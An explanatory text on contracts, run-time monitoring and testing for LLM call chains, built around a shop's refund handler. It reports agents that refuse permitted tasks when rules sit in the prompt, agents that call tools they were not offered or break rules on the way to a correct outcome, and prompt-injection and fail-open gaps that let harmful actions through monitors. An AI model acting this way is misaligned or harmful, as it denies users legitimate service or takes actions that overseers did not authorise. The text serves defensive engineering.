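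In the last test, Santos replaced one of the five records with a wrong one that fitted the schema and cited a plausible rule. Accuracy fell by 31.5 points with one worker and by 46 to 48.5 points with several. About nine runs in ten still passed all the checks. The workers later replaced the planted record in about 78% of cases, but by then other workers had often used it, and the replacement could be wrong too. A wrong answer that wins a vote would also reach the next call as a valid record with nothing marking it as doubtful.

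## What must the surrounding code check at each model call?

If the code between two calls checks only that a record fits its schema, a wrong record that fits will pass to the next call. When the refund handler's second call returns an order number, for example, the code could also confirm that the order belongs to the customer who complained. A contract specifies the checks a call needs, covering what must be true before the call, what the request must contain, and what must be true of the reply.

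### Why the caller has to check

Contracts come from ordinary software. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, compared calling a function to hiring a courier in Paris. The customer must provide a parcel of at most 5 kilograms and pay 100 francs. The courier must then deliver it within four hours, but has no obligation if the parcel is too heavy. The customer's duties correspond to a function's precondition, and the courier's to its postcondition. A broken precondition is a bug in the caller, and a broken postcondition is a bug in the function.

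Meyer used this division to argue against defensive programming, the habit of testing every condition everywhere in case someone else forgot to. Redundant tests add code, which can have its own bugs. If one party is responsible for each condition, and one step's postcondition implies the next step's precondition, nobody needs to test that precondition again.

That works because a programmer can find and fix the bug in a function. But nobody can fix a model so that its replies always satisfy a postcondition. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, conclude that the postcondition of a model call holds only where the program checks it, so the caller has to do work that Meyer left to the function. Once code has confirmed that order 48213 belongs to the customer, later steps can rely on that without checking again, as Meyer intended.

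For the shop's third call, the precondition might be that the database returned exactly one order. The request would have to contain the current policy and clearly mark where the customer's message begins and ends. The reply would have to fit the schema and cite a rule that is in the policy.

### Three ways to hold a spending limit

Weng and colleagues distinguish three levels of assurance for a constraint such as the shop's rule that a manager must approve refunds above 200 euros.

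At the weakest level, the limit appears only in the prompt. The fourth template includes an instruction never to choose payment above 200 euros, but nothing checks that the model follows it. The limit fails whenever the model makes a mistake or text in the customer's message leads it to ignore the instruction.

At the second level, code compares the amount with the limit of 200 before running the payment function, and stops if the amount is higher. This fails only if the check has a bug. A likely bug is testing the amount that the second call extracted from the message when the payment function takes its amount from somewhere else.

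At the strongest level, the handler has no means of exceeding the limit. The program could leave the payment function out of the fourth call's options whenever the order cost more than 200 euros. The payment provider can also enforce a limit. The payments company Stripe lets a business create access keys with read, write or no access to each kind of record, and recommends them especially for AI agents. A key without write access to refunds could not issue one, whatever the model replied. Stripe also offers payment tokens with a maximum amount and an expiry date for purchases made through agents. A refund account with a similar cap would enforce the shop's limit outside both the prompt and the handler's code. Weng and colleagues say that this kind of constraint does not fail, though that assumes somebody has set it up correctly.

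### What 40 open-source agents check

Weng and colleagues examined 496 call sites, the places where a program builds a request, calls a model and acts on the reply. The sites come from 40 popular open-source agents with 13.4 million lines of code, including the coding agents Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. One reply can have several uses, so they split the replies into 917 outputs and traced where each one went. Of these outputs, 48% could reach control flow or execution, meaning they could decide which operations run or could themselves run as code. Among the outputs that could do this, 40% were free text rather than, for example, a choice from a list, and 73% went only to the program or to other models, so no user saw them before they took effect.

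Reading the code shows which checks exist, but a missing check leaves no trace. To find the missing ones, Weng and colleagues needed a list of the constraints each call ought to have, made without looking at the constraints it did have. They used four agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, each with access to different material:

1. The first agent read the code and described what the call had to achieve. Every statement had to stay true if a developer replaced the prompt format, schema, parser and checks.
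2. The second saw only this description. It listed ways the call could fail and proposed constraints to prevent them. It kept a constraint only if a specific failure could happen without it, if it ruled out no legitimate behaviour, and if the other constraints did not already imply it.
3. The third saw only the code and recorded the constraints that the program implemented.
4. The fourth compared the two lists and gave each expected constraint a verdict.

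For the shop's third call, the first agent might write that the step decides whether the policy allows a refund, so that a later step can pay or refuse it. From this, the second agent could infer that the verdict must be about the right order, without knowing that the template asks for JSON.

The programs missed or only partly met 63% of the 2,699 expected constraints. Of all the expected constraints, they covered 39% for only some values or some paths through the code, had nothing corresponding to 15%, allowed the behaviour that another 5% forbade, and enforced 4% too late or too weakly.

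| Phase | Implemented constraints that the program enforces | Expected constraints not fully met |
|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 99% | 62% |
| In the request | 33% | 47% |
| After the call | 97% | 72% |

Replies look well guarded in the first column but badly guarded in the second. Many of the existing checks keep the program running. After the call, 557 constraints extract or tidy the usable part of a reply and 479 handle errors or retry, while only 114 test whether a value belongs to a permitted list or range. Programs also rely on the prompt for requirements that code could easily check. The prompt in TradingAgents, a financial agent, specifies at most eight market indicators with exact names, but the code checks only that the reply contains a tool call. Weng and colleagues found 268 requirements about form that appeared only in a prompt, although code could have checked them.

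At 82% of the call sites, code checked something both before and after the call, but only 5.3% of the sites satisfied their whole expected contract. Such a low figure is to be expected when individual constraints are often unmet. A call with four expected constraints, each met 37% of the time, would meet all four only about 2% of the time if the constraints were independent. It is more worrying that call sites whose outputs could steer the program did little better than the others, with 61% of their constraints unmet against 66%. Where a constraint required a capability to be absent, it was absent in only 25% of cases.

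### How checks fall short

Ten patterns account for 99% of the 1,697 gaps. The table gives the number of gaps for each, with an invented example from the refund handler.

| Pattern | Gaps | How it might look in the refund handler |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked inputs | 330 | The third call runs although the database found no order |
| Too much authority | 90 | The call that writes the apology can also make payments |
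| Underspecified prompt | 242 | The template does not say which date starts the 30 days |
| Faulty assembly of the request | 93 | Nothing marks where the customer's message ends |
| Partial format check | 249 | Code accepts an empty reason |
| Unchecked content | 253 | Code accepts a reason that cites a rule the policy lacks |
| Fail-open handling | 146 | Code treats an unreadable verdict as "eligible" |
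| Unvalidated action | 138 | Code runs an action that was not on the list |
| Check only in the prompt | 43 | Only the template mentions the 200-euro limit |
| Check on some paths only | 101 | Code applies the limit at first but not after a retry |

A check can miss replies that the programmer did not anticipate, as in STORM, a program that researches and writes long articles. STORM asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and requests either "Yes." or "No." with a reason. The code rejects the topic if the reply begins with "No" and approves it otherwise. It would therefore approve the topic if the reply began with a lowercase "no" or the model declined to answer. If the code looked for "Yes." instead, it would reject the topic after any unexpected reply.

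Fail-open handling can also disable other safeguards. Gemini CLI has an optional feature in which a model checks each proposed tool call against a security policy. Five of the feature's six possible outcomes allow the call, because the code treats an empty reply, an unreadable reply or a failed request as approval. Two later guards would block the call if the feature reported an error, but it reports every failure as an ordinary approval.

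What a program should do after a failed check depends on what the call is for. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) describes a contract layer around every model call. When a reply breaks a condition, the layer tries again with a new prompt that contains the error message and any earlier ones, so that the model does not keep repeating the same errors. If the retries run out, the program continues with the unverified output or a safe default rather than stopping. That would suit the shop's apology, since an imperfect one is better than none. For a payment, the only reasonable default is to pass the case to an employee.

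### From gaps to failures

Weng and colleagues reviewed all 1,697 gaps by hand and set aside 83% because they could not cause a security failure. The largest group, 716 gaps, arose before there was any reply, and in 303 cases another check stopped the bad value. They also set aside gaps that could only crash a run or lower its quality, so the remaining figures exclude mistakes that would merely annoy a customer.

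That left 290 gaps. For 114 of them, the missing constraint would have blocked or narrowed the route to harm. One fix can close several gaps, so Weng and colleagues grouped the 114 into 60 mechanisms and tested whether each could cause its harmful effect in practice, and 38 did. An ordinary mistake by the model, without any attacker, could trigger more than a third of the 60. In all five test runs of the agent JARVIS, for instance, the model chose a tool that the program had not offered it.

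They then wrote the smallest patch they could for each of the 38 to enforce the missing constraint in code. The patches were between 1 and 366 lines long, and they stopped the original failure in all 38 cases and a variation of it in 35. The existing unit tests could run for 19 of the patched mechanisms, and all passed. In 23 cases the patch left no related route open.

Some of the other 15 needed a judgement about meaning that a fixed pattern cannot make. A second model call could make that judgement, but it may repeat the first one's mistakes. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another, and used ordinary code to score whether each agent had kept its contract. When both agents ran on the same model, they failed together in 90% of the tasks in which either failed. A bad handoff could explain part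 of this, but the link became significantly weaker when the second agent ran on a different model. Multiplying the two failure rates would therefore underestimate how often a checker misses an error.

The 38 failures show what can happen but don't measure how often it does. Weng and colleagues used only one model, deepseek-v4-flash, to test the mechanisms that depend on a model's reply, and they tried each mechanism at most ten times. In 15 of the 22 cases that did not trigger, the model or the provider's safety mechanism refused to produce the harmful value, so those programs depend on a refusal that another model might not make.

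### A yardstick drafted by a model

The 63% depends on a list of constraints that GPT-5.6 Sol drafted. If the list was too demanding, every program would appear to check too little. Weng and colleagues answer that two reviewers judged every expected constraint without access to the code during this step, and a third settled their disagreements. Agreement between the two, corrected for chance, was 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Cohen's kappa, a more familiar measure, was only 0.60, but kappa can be low when reviewers approve nearly everything, as they did here.

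Details of the code could have leaked into the descriptions, because the first agent wrote them with the code in view. The reviewers flagged 48 descriptions as too close to the implementation, but leaving these out changed the share of unmet constraints by less than one percentage point. Also, 15% of the expected constraints have no counterpart in the code, so the model can't have copied them from it.

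This is a good answer to the worry about leakage. It is less convincing as evidence that the list is right, because approving a sensible draft is easier than writing a list from scratch, and the three reviewers also wrote the paper. Weng and colleagues accept that other analysts might include slightly different constraints, but the differences could be larger than that. The run-time failures are firmer evidence, since the programs actually misbehaved and a check stopped them. The finding that common checks miss important cases is safer to rely on than the exact figure of 63%.

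### Contracts over a whole run

A check at one call site cannot enforce a rule that spans several steps. A limit of 200 euros per refund doesn't prevent ten refunds of 150 euros. A shop might also require approval before a large refund and confirmation after every refund.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which checks rules like these against the sequence of an agent's tool calls. It uses assume-guarantee contracts, which engineers developed for designing complex systems from components. Each contract combines an assumption about what the environment must provide, such as valid authorisation data from a policy service, with a guarantee about what the agent must do in return, such as keeping refunds within the authorised limit. If the service supplies bad data, ContrAgent records a failed assumption instead of a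 violation by the agent.

The contracts use a logic with operators for time, including G for "always", F for "eventually" and U for "until". In one of Xiao and colleagues' examples, an agent needs approval before it pays a refund and may not refund more than 42 dollars:

(¬refund U approval) ∧ G(refund → amount ≤ 42)

Suppose the agent has approval and proposes a refund of 50 dollars. No later event could make this call satisfy the contract, so ContrAgent blocks it before it runs. The formula also requires an approval at some point, so a session in which nobody asked for a refund would fail too. The shop could avoid this by replacing the first part with (¬refund U approval) ∨ G ¬refund, which also accepts sessions without a refund.

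The rule about confirmations works differently:

G(refund → F confirmation)

After a refund, the obligation under this contract is pending, because the agent may still send the confirmation. ContrAgent can't block an action because of a pending obligation, but at the end of the session it reminds the agent of any that remain. If the agent still doesn't send the confirmation, the contract fails.

A model first translates a written policy into contracts, which are formulas built from a fixed vocabulary of tests, such as whether the agent called a certain tool or how many times. People review the contracts, and software checks whether any contradict each other. Each contract works as a small state machine that ordinary code updates at every tool call. The checking uses no model, so the same sequence of calls always gets the same result, usually in less than a millisecond. When ContrAgent blocks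 a call, it sends the agent the reason, for example that the agent must check the policy first. A contract can also redirect the call to a safer tool or refer it to a person.

### How well run-time monitoring works

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven areas such as banking and hotels. Each task has written rules that permit or forbid the customer's request. The agent ran on gemini-2.5-flash.

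| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | none |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model judges every call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

Putting the rules in the prompt made the agent refuse permitted tasks, especially when there were many rules. With ten or more, it completed only 18% of permitted tasks. On a weaker model, gemini-2.5-flash-lite, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, down from 94%, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

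This kind of monitor catches only what its contracts cover. When Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models, the same contracts caught about 75% of the 5,435 unsafe runs. They caught only 55% for gemini-2.5-flash, the model in the live test, so the 98% may not hold under other conditions. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent was developed from that company's software.

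Contracts can also show when an agent gets the right result but breaks rules along the way. On τ²-bench, another set of customer-service tasks, Claude 3.7 reached the right outcome in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the subject, but never without breaking at least one rule. Nearly all of this drop to zero came from a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, it completed 19% to 59% of tasks correctly while following the other rules.

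How much a monitor detects depends on how closely its rules fit the task. On R-Judge, a collection of 571 records of safe and unsafe agent behaviour, ContrAgent flagged 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of the records it flagged were unsafe. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested a different monitor on the same records. That monitor used five general rules, such as that every payment needs an earlier approval, and flagged only 24% of the unsafe records and 16% of the safe ones. Xiao and colleagues derived ContrAgent's contracts from R-Judge's own list of risks, which probably explains much of the difference and makes their result a poor guide to tasks without such a list.

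The monitor also needs a record of the right events. Kekatos and colleagues applied their five rules to recorded runs from AgentDojo, which tests agents against prompt injection. In this attack, the model obeys text in an agent's data as if it were an instruction. The rules flagged 70% of the successful attacks but also 29% of the harmless runs. In each AgentDojo run, the user writes one message at the start and cannot approve anything afterward, so the rules flagged payments whether or not they were harmful.

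The monitor did better when it flagged only transfers to payees that had not appeared in earlier account data. False alarms on the banking tasks fell from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, while detection of successful attacks fell only from 79% to 70%. However, an attacker who can write into that data can make a stranger look like a known payee. Kekatos and colleagues closed this gap, for the attacks they tested, by trusting a payee only if a lookup that the agent had actually made returned the name. The shop's approval system should likewise record each approval itself, with the order number and the amount, so that a customer's claim that "the manager already agreed" never counts as one.

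## How are chains of model calls tested?

The checks in the refund handler's code act on one reply at a time, while a customer is waiting. They can block a payment above the limit, but they don't measure how often the third call misjudges a claim. To measure that before customers are affected, the developer has to test the chain. The cheapest tests don't call a model at all, while the most expensive run all five calls and examine everything that happened.

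### From mocked replies to whole runs

A unit test runs a small piece of code on its own. If the code depends on a model, the developer can replace the model with a mock, a stand-in that returns replies written in advance or recorded from an earlier run. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, recommend this because getting a real model to do one particular thing, such as call a certain tool, can take many attempts. A unit test for the refund handler might look like this:

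```python
def test_unreadable_verdict_goes_to_employee():
    model = MockModel(replies=[
        "refund request",
        '{"order": 48213, "amount": 39}',
        "The policy seems to cover this.",
    ])
    result = handle_refund(kettle_message, model, payments)
    assert result.action == "employee"
    assert payments.made == []
```

The third mocked reply is not the JSON that the template asks for, and the test fails if the handler treats it as an approval. The test takes milliseconds, costs almost nothing and gives the same result every time. But it does not test the prompts. If somebody deleted the refund policy from the third template, every test with mocked replies would still pass.

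Property checks use real replies but need no stored answers, because they test for properties that every output must have. The contract for each call already lists some of these properties, such as that the reason must cite a rule in the policy. The developer can add others, such as that the apology must name the amount the program paid. The checks work on any complaint, including thousands that nobody has graded. They would catch an apology that promises 93 euros instead of 39, but not a wrong verdict that cites a real rule.

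Metamorphic tests check whether the output responds correctly to a change in the input, which may be clear even when nobody knows the right output for a complaint. Changing the customer's name or adding a story about a birthday party should not affect the verdict. Changing the delivery date of an unused kettle from 28 days ago to 31 should turn an approval into a refusal. Changing only the order date should not affect the verdict, so this test would expose a model that counts the 30 days from the order date instead of the delivery date. A model that approved every claim would pass all the tests in which the verdict should stay the same. Replies also vary by chance, so the developer needs to run each version of the input several times to judge whether a difference is due to the change.

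*Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a tool that generates related tests from recorded conversations. For an airline's customer-service agent, one test replays a booking cancellation. Another changes one step so that the customer asks for a reservation's details before the agent has looked one up. The agent passes this second test only if it finds the reservation first or asks which one the customer means.

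An evaluation set takes more work to build, because people have to decide what counts as a correct output. For the third call, it might contain 200 old complaints, each with its order record and an experienced employee's verdict. It would show how often the call is wrong and on what kinds of claim, if it includes awkward cases such as the kettle ordered 33 days ago. But because each complaint comes with the correct order record, testing the third call separately can't show what it does when the second call has picked the wrong order.

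End-to-end tests can show this by running the whole chain against a test database and a fake payment provider. The developer judges the run from its trace. In Kohl and colleagues' system, a trace covers one user message and the agent's response, with a separate entry for each operation, such as a request to the model or the use of a tool. Ordinary code can check those entries. The final message alone can be misleading, since it may include a confirmation that 39 euros are on their way when the payment function never ran. The trace would show this, as well as where a wrong order number first appeared.

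Such tests take more preparation. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that the developer has to specify what the user and the tools may change during the test, and how to compare expectations written in plain language with the agent's actions and their effects. Each run of the refund handler also needs five model calls, so the shop can do fewer runs and will probably miss rare failures.

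The usual advice is to arrange tests in a pyramid, with many small tests at the bottom and a few complete runs at the top. In the version Kohl and colleagues describe, the tests in each layer run only after those below have passed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar pyramid for agents because the lower layers are faster and the upper ones give more confidence. The documentation of LangChain, a framework for building agents, similarly divides tests into unit tests with fakes, integration tests over a real network, and evaluations of the agent's path through a task.

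### How many runs are enough

With a mocked reply, one pass settles the matter until somebody changes the code. With a real model, a pass is one draw from a distribution, so the share of passes only estimates the true rate. If the refund handler fails on a share p of complaints, the probability that n independent runs all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ

At a failure rate of 1%, a developer would see 100 clean runs in a row 37% of the time. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with n clean runs at 95% confidence, set this probability to 0.05 and solve for p:

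p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. So 300 runs without a failure support a failure rate below 1%, and 3,000 support a rate below 0.1%. For the refund handler, 3,000 runs take 15,000 model calls. To support a rate below 1%, the developer needs about 470 runs in total if one fails, and about 630 if two fail.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the test complaints resemble those the shop will receive. Running the kettle complaint 300 times bounds the failure rate for that complaint only. Running 60 complaints five times each reveals less about the overall failure rate than running 300 different complaints once each, because a hard complaint may fail all five times. Clean runs on kettle and toaster complaints, however many, are little evidence that the chain will handle a complaint about a gift card.

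Scores from small evaluation sets are also less precise than they look. If the third call is right on 45 of 50 stored complaints, its accuracy on similar complaints could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%.

Ordinary test suites expect every test to pass, which works badly for model calls. If a call succeeds 98% of the time, a suite of 100 independent cases will pass in full only 13% of the time, even when nothing has changed. A better test would run each case repeatedly and require a minimum share of passes. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) observes that general frameworks such as PyTest have no built-in support for this, and calls for tools that can test the distribution of results and replay recorded runs.

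### Models as graders

Code can compare the third call's verdict with a stored answer, but it can't determine whether an apology sounds sincere. People can, but few would want to read 3,000 apologies after every change to the template. Many developers therefore use a model judge, which grades each output against set criteria. Since the judge can be wrong, they also need to compare its grades with those people give to a sample of the outputs.

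A high rate of agreement may mean little. In one validation sample in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), the judge agreed with the human graders on 102 of 105 responses about whether a description was faithful. But it had labelled every response faithful, so it missed all three that the human graders considered inaccurate. Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of agreement:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

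pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. A judge that always gives the same label agrees with people exactly as often as expected by chance. pₒ and pₑ are both 102/105, so κ is 0.

If most of the shop's apologies are fine, the developer should therefore measure the share of bad ones that the judge catches. This requires a fair number of bad apologies, which the developer may have to write. The share also affects the calculation for clean runs. If the judge catches only four in five bad apologies, 300 clean grades support "below 1.25%" instead of "below 1%", even if the judge's miss rate is known exactly.

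Human grades are not a fixed standard either, since Shankar and colleagues found that graders change their criteria as they read outputs. An employee might approve 20 apologies, then read one that promises the money "by tomorrow" and decide that no apology should promise a date. Some of the first 20 may now fail. Dingler cites their work as evidence that checking outputs by eye is unreliable even when done carefully. It makes sense for graders to read a batch of outputs before settling the criteria, and to regrade the early ones afterwards.

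The accuracy of current judges depends heavily on the task, and it is high when the criterion is definite. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol sorted answers to factual questions into three categories, and its labels matched those of human graders 90% to 93% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82 to 0.88. It ranked the four tested models in the same order as the human graders did. For all four, it labeled slightly more answers complete than the human graders did, by an average of 1.4 percentage points.

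*Legal Research Bench* (2026) compared three model judges with three attorneys on 341 grading items. Measured against the attorneys' majority verdict, the judges had a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73, higher than the attorneys' own 0.64. The attorneys agreed with their majority on only 83.4% of items, so if all three gave every item a pass or a fail, they must have split two to one on about half of them. The judges' higher kappa therefore may not mean that they graded better than the attorneys. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that when human graders disagree, combining their grades into one label often makes model judges appear to match or surpass people.

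Model judges can also agree with each other without agreeing with people, so their consistency isn't evidence that they are right. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three model judges and three people score legal reasoning about human rights cases. On comprehensiveness, the judges' agreement with each other was 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the people's was 0.09. Each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the people's average, at 0.16 to 0.33. The people agreed so little that their average was an unreliable standard, which probably explains part of the weak correlation.

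Long traces are harder to grade than short answers. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a judge model pairs of agent runs on the same command-line task, one successful and one failed. With ordinary scoring, the judge rated the successful run higher 73.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores were also so coarse that 27% of comparisons ended in a tie. Kwok and colleagues therefore averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. If a judge gives a probability of 0.6 to a score of 4 and 0.4 to a score of 5, the result is 4.4 instead of 4. With a 20-level scale, this raised accuracy to 77.5%, and combining three criteria raised it to 78.3%. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, so current judges may do better.

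Some errors are systematic, and developers can guard against them. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) lists several from earlier research. Judges that compare two outputs are influenced by the order in which the outputs appear, and judges tend to favour text that they generated. Grading each output in a separate prompt avoids the order effect, and using a judge from another model family may reduce the bias towards its own text. Subasic and colleagues' experiments suggest that rewording the grading prompt can also change the grades. A shop that wants to compare this month's score with last month's should keep both the judge and its prompt fixed.

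On this evidence, asking a judge whether an apology blames the customer is safer than asking it to rate the apology's quality from 1 to 5. To find out whether the right customer got the right amount, the shop should use ordinary code to check the payment record.

### How much testing developers do

Most published evidence comes from open-source projects, where researchers can read the tests. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the unit tests of 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications. Tools and workflows, the parts that behave most like conventional software, received over 70% of the testing effort. The part in which the model plans what to do received less than 5%, and prompts appeared in only about 1% of tests. Methods made for variable output, such as the DeepEval library, were about as rare. Developers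 mostly adapted familiar techniques, such as checking that a reply contains an expected item instead of requiring an exact match.

Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, looked beyond unit tests. They studied 157 agent projects that had at least 100 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub in May 2026, and searched the code, documentation and configuration for signs of testing. A project could count in several categories:

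| Kind of test | Projects that had it |
|---|---|
| Conventional tests | 87.3% |
| Tests of security or safety | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks | 49.7% |
| Tests aimed at prompt injection or similar attacks | 5.1% |

Some of the evaluations in the third row resemble the end-to-end tests described above. Gemini CLI, for example, has evaluations that check whether the agent chooses the expected sequence of tools. Half of the projects had something of this kind, which is consistent with Hasan and colleagues' 1% because the first figure counts projects with at least one example and the second counts individual tests. Dai and colleagues recorded only whether a project contained such tests, so a single weak evaluation counted as much as a thorough set. They also could not see tests that companies keep outside the public code, and did not measure how closely reviewers agreed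 when developing the categories.

Existing tests can also miss faults. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran the existing tests of ten popular agents and measured their coverage of the code that depends on a model's output. In the refund handler, this would include the code that reads the verdict and runs the chosen action. Line coverage is the share of lines that the tests run. Branch coverage is the share of outcomes they reach at decision points, such as both sides of an "if". The researchers also planted small faults in this code and counted how many made at least one test fail, which is called the mutation score. The table shows four of the agents and the average for all ten.

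| Agent | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 93% | 83% | 71% |
| OpenClaw | 57% | 51% | 53% |
| GPT Researcher | 11% | 11% | 4% |
| RD-Agent | 5% | 7% | 4% |
| Average of ten agents | 44% | 41% | 34% |

On average, the tests missed two-thirds of the planted faults. Some were in code that no test ran, but in other cases a test ran the faulty code and still passed. The tests reached every outcome at 26% of 700 sampled decision points and no outcome at 50%. They did best on code that handles tool calls, where a schema defines the possible inputs, and much worse on code that recovers from errors or coordinates the agent's steps.

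In *Testing the Untestable?*, Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues (2025) analysed 99 reports by students who had built 21 applications around language models. The students most often tested by hand, trying inputs either with a goal in mind or with no plan. Fewer wrote automated unit tests, and fewer still wrote automated tests of whether the parts worked together, although the course taught these techniques and testing counted towards the grade.

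Dingler offers an economic explanation for why developers neglect to test prompts. A conventional test suite is practically free to run, but an evaluation costs money every time. The number of model calls is the size of the evaluation set times the number of runs per input times the number of calls in the chain. If the shop ran 200 complaints five times each through its five calls, it would pay for 5,000 model calls, plus any calls to a judge, whenever somebody changed a sentence in a template. Developers see this recurring cost but not the failures that the evaluation prevents. Dingler gives no measurements to support this explanation, but it is consistent with developers testing tools much more than prompts.

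The gaps that Xiong and colleagues found seem to exist because realistic mocks are hard to make. Cost can't explain the gaps, since tests with mocked replies need no model calls. All ten agents already used mocks extensively, which Xiong and colleagues say agrees with *Tangent*, a 2026 study by Pan and colleagues of how developers test agent applications. A reply may pass through several parts of a program before it reaches the code under test, and each part relies on certain fields, earlier steps and stored values. Kimi Code has reusable helpers that build valid replies and whole sequences of them, whereas OpenClaw's developers set up mocks in a more improvised way.

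Xiong and colleagues built HarnessTester, which generates tests for agents. A model writes the tests. It is told how to keep mocks realistic and can look up the definitions of the data types the code expects. Its tests detected 43 of 250 known past bugs, while the best general-purpose generator in the comparison detected 2. HarnessTester also found 122 bugs in the agents' latest versions, 88 of them previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper was submitted.

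## What happens when the prompt or the model changes?

A test result applies to a chain as it was when it was tested. Suppose the refund handler passes all its tests in March and starts refusing valid claims in June, although nobody has touched the code or the templates. The provider may have changed the model. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Assurance*, a guide by engineers at the consultancy Thoughtworks, that providers sometimes update the models they host without announcing it, and retire versions within 12 to 18 months of general release. Even a shop that never edits a prompt will have to move its five calls to a new model every year or so.

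### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

In the best-known measurement of such a change, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one test, they gave each version 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and asked it to think step by step about whether each was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's answers averaged 638 characters in March but about four in June, because the June version skipped the reasoning. It also called nearly every number composite, which gives a score of about 50% when half the numbers are composite.

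Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that this showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. A model gets its abilities mainly from its initial training, which is too expensive to repeat, but its behaviour depends heavily on cheaper later training, which providers repeat regularly. They were responding to the study's first version, which had tested only prime numbers. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version called almost all of them prime and the June version called almost all of them composite. They concluded that both versions were guessing and that only the guess had changed.

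The figures of 84% and 51% come from the revised paper, which added composite numbers and still found a large drop. This is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's result because the two tests used different composite numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues picked theirs at random, and about four in five composite numbers in their range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version could often identify these as composite when it wrote out its steps, as when it rejected 16,450 because it is even. The June version may have kept this ability, but the old prompt no longer brought it out.

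Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this is little comfort to developers, whose applications can break either way. The distinction affects the repair, though, since a new prompt may recover an ability the model still has. But developers first have to notice the change. The programmer Simon Willison suggested at the time that OpenAI's lack of release notes "may be the biggest story here" (Willison, 2023).

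### A different kind of regression test

A regression test reruns cases that used to work. In ordinary software, a single failure usually means somebody has introduced a bug. Ma, Yang and Kästner argue in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2024) that this standard does not suit language models. In experiments from 2023, they used four prompts to have five OpenAI models, released between March 2022 and September 2023, label online comments and software discussions as toxic or non-toxic. They treated each move from an older model to a newer one as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the 80 combinations of update, prompt and dataset.

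The best prompt also depended on the model. On the online comments, a detailed description of toxicity was the most accurate prompt for the first four models. With the fifth model, that prompt's accuracy was 73%, down from 93% with the fourth, and a short prompt with two examples was 9 percentage points more accurate.

Of the updates that raised overall accuracy, 88% still turned at least one correct answer into a wrong one. A test suite that required every previously passing case to pass again would therefore reject those updates. Developers also can't find all the cases at risk by looking for those where the model's answers vary between runs, because in 64% of the cases that went wrong, the model had given the same answer in all 20 repeated runs.

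Average accuracy can hide such losses. Among the software discussions, 90% of the cases that went wrong were toxic, although only 42.5% of all the discussions were toxic. Only 41 of the 1,000 online comments were toxic, so a program that labelled every comment non-toxic would have scored 95.9%, better than any model with any prompt in the study. Ma and colleagues recommend testing slices, which are groups of similar cases, and failing an update only when a slice's score drops by more than a set margin. They also want developers to record both the prompt and model versions and to allow for variation between runs.

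Recent evidence on updates is thinner. In April 2026, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li compared seven Claude models, from Opus 3 to Opus 4.6, in *Test Before You Deploy*. They entered 25 programming prompts by hand in Claude's web interface, three to five times each. Code for logins and database queries remained stable, but output for tasks that required JSON did not. For example, Opus 4.5 added extra fields around its output, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which Chishti and colleagues interpret as a sign of an unannounced change. With so few runs, chance is at least as good an explanation.

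Unannounced changes do happen, though. Chishti and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on three faults that affected Sonnet 4 in 2025 while the developer interface stayed the same. One sent up to 16% of requests to the wrong place, and another inserted stray characters into replies. *The Format Tax* gives a better-measured example of how much a change of model can affect results. In its forced-XML test, gpt-5-nano's successor did far worse than the older model.

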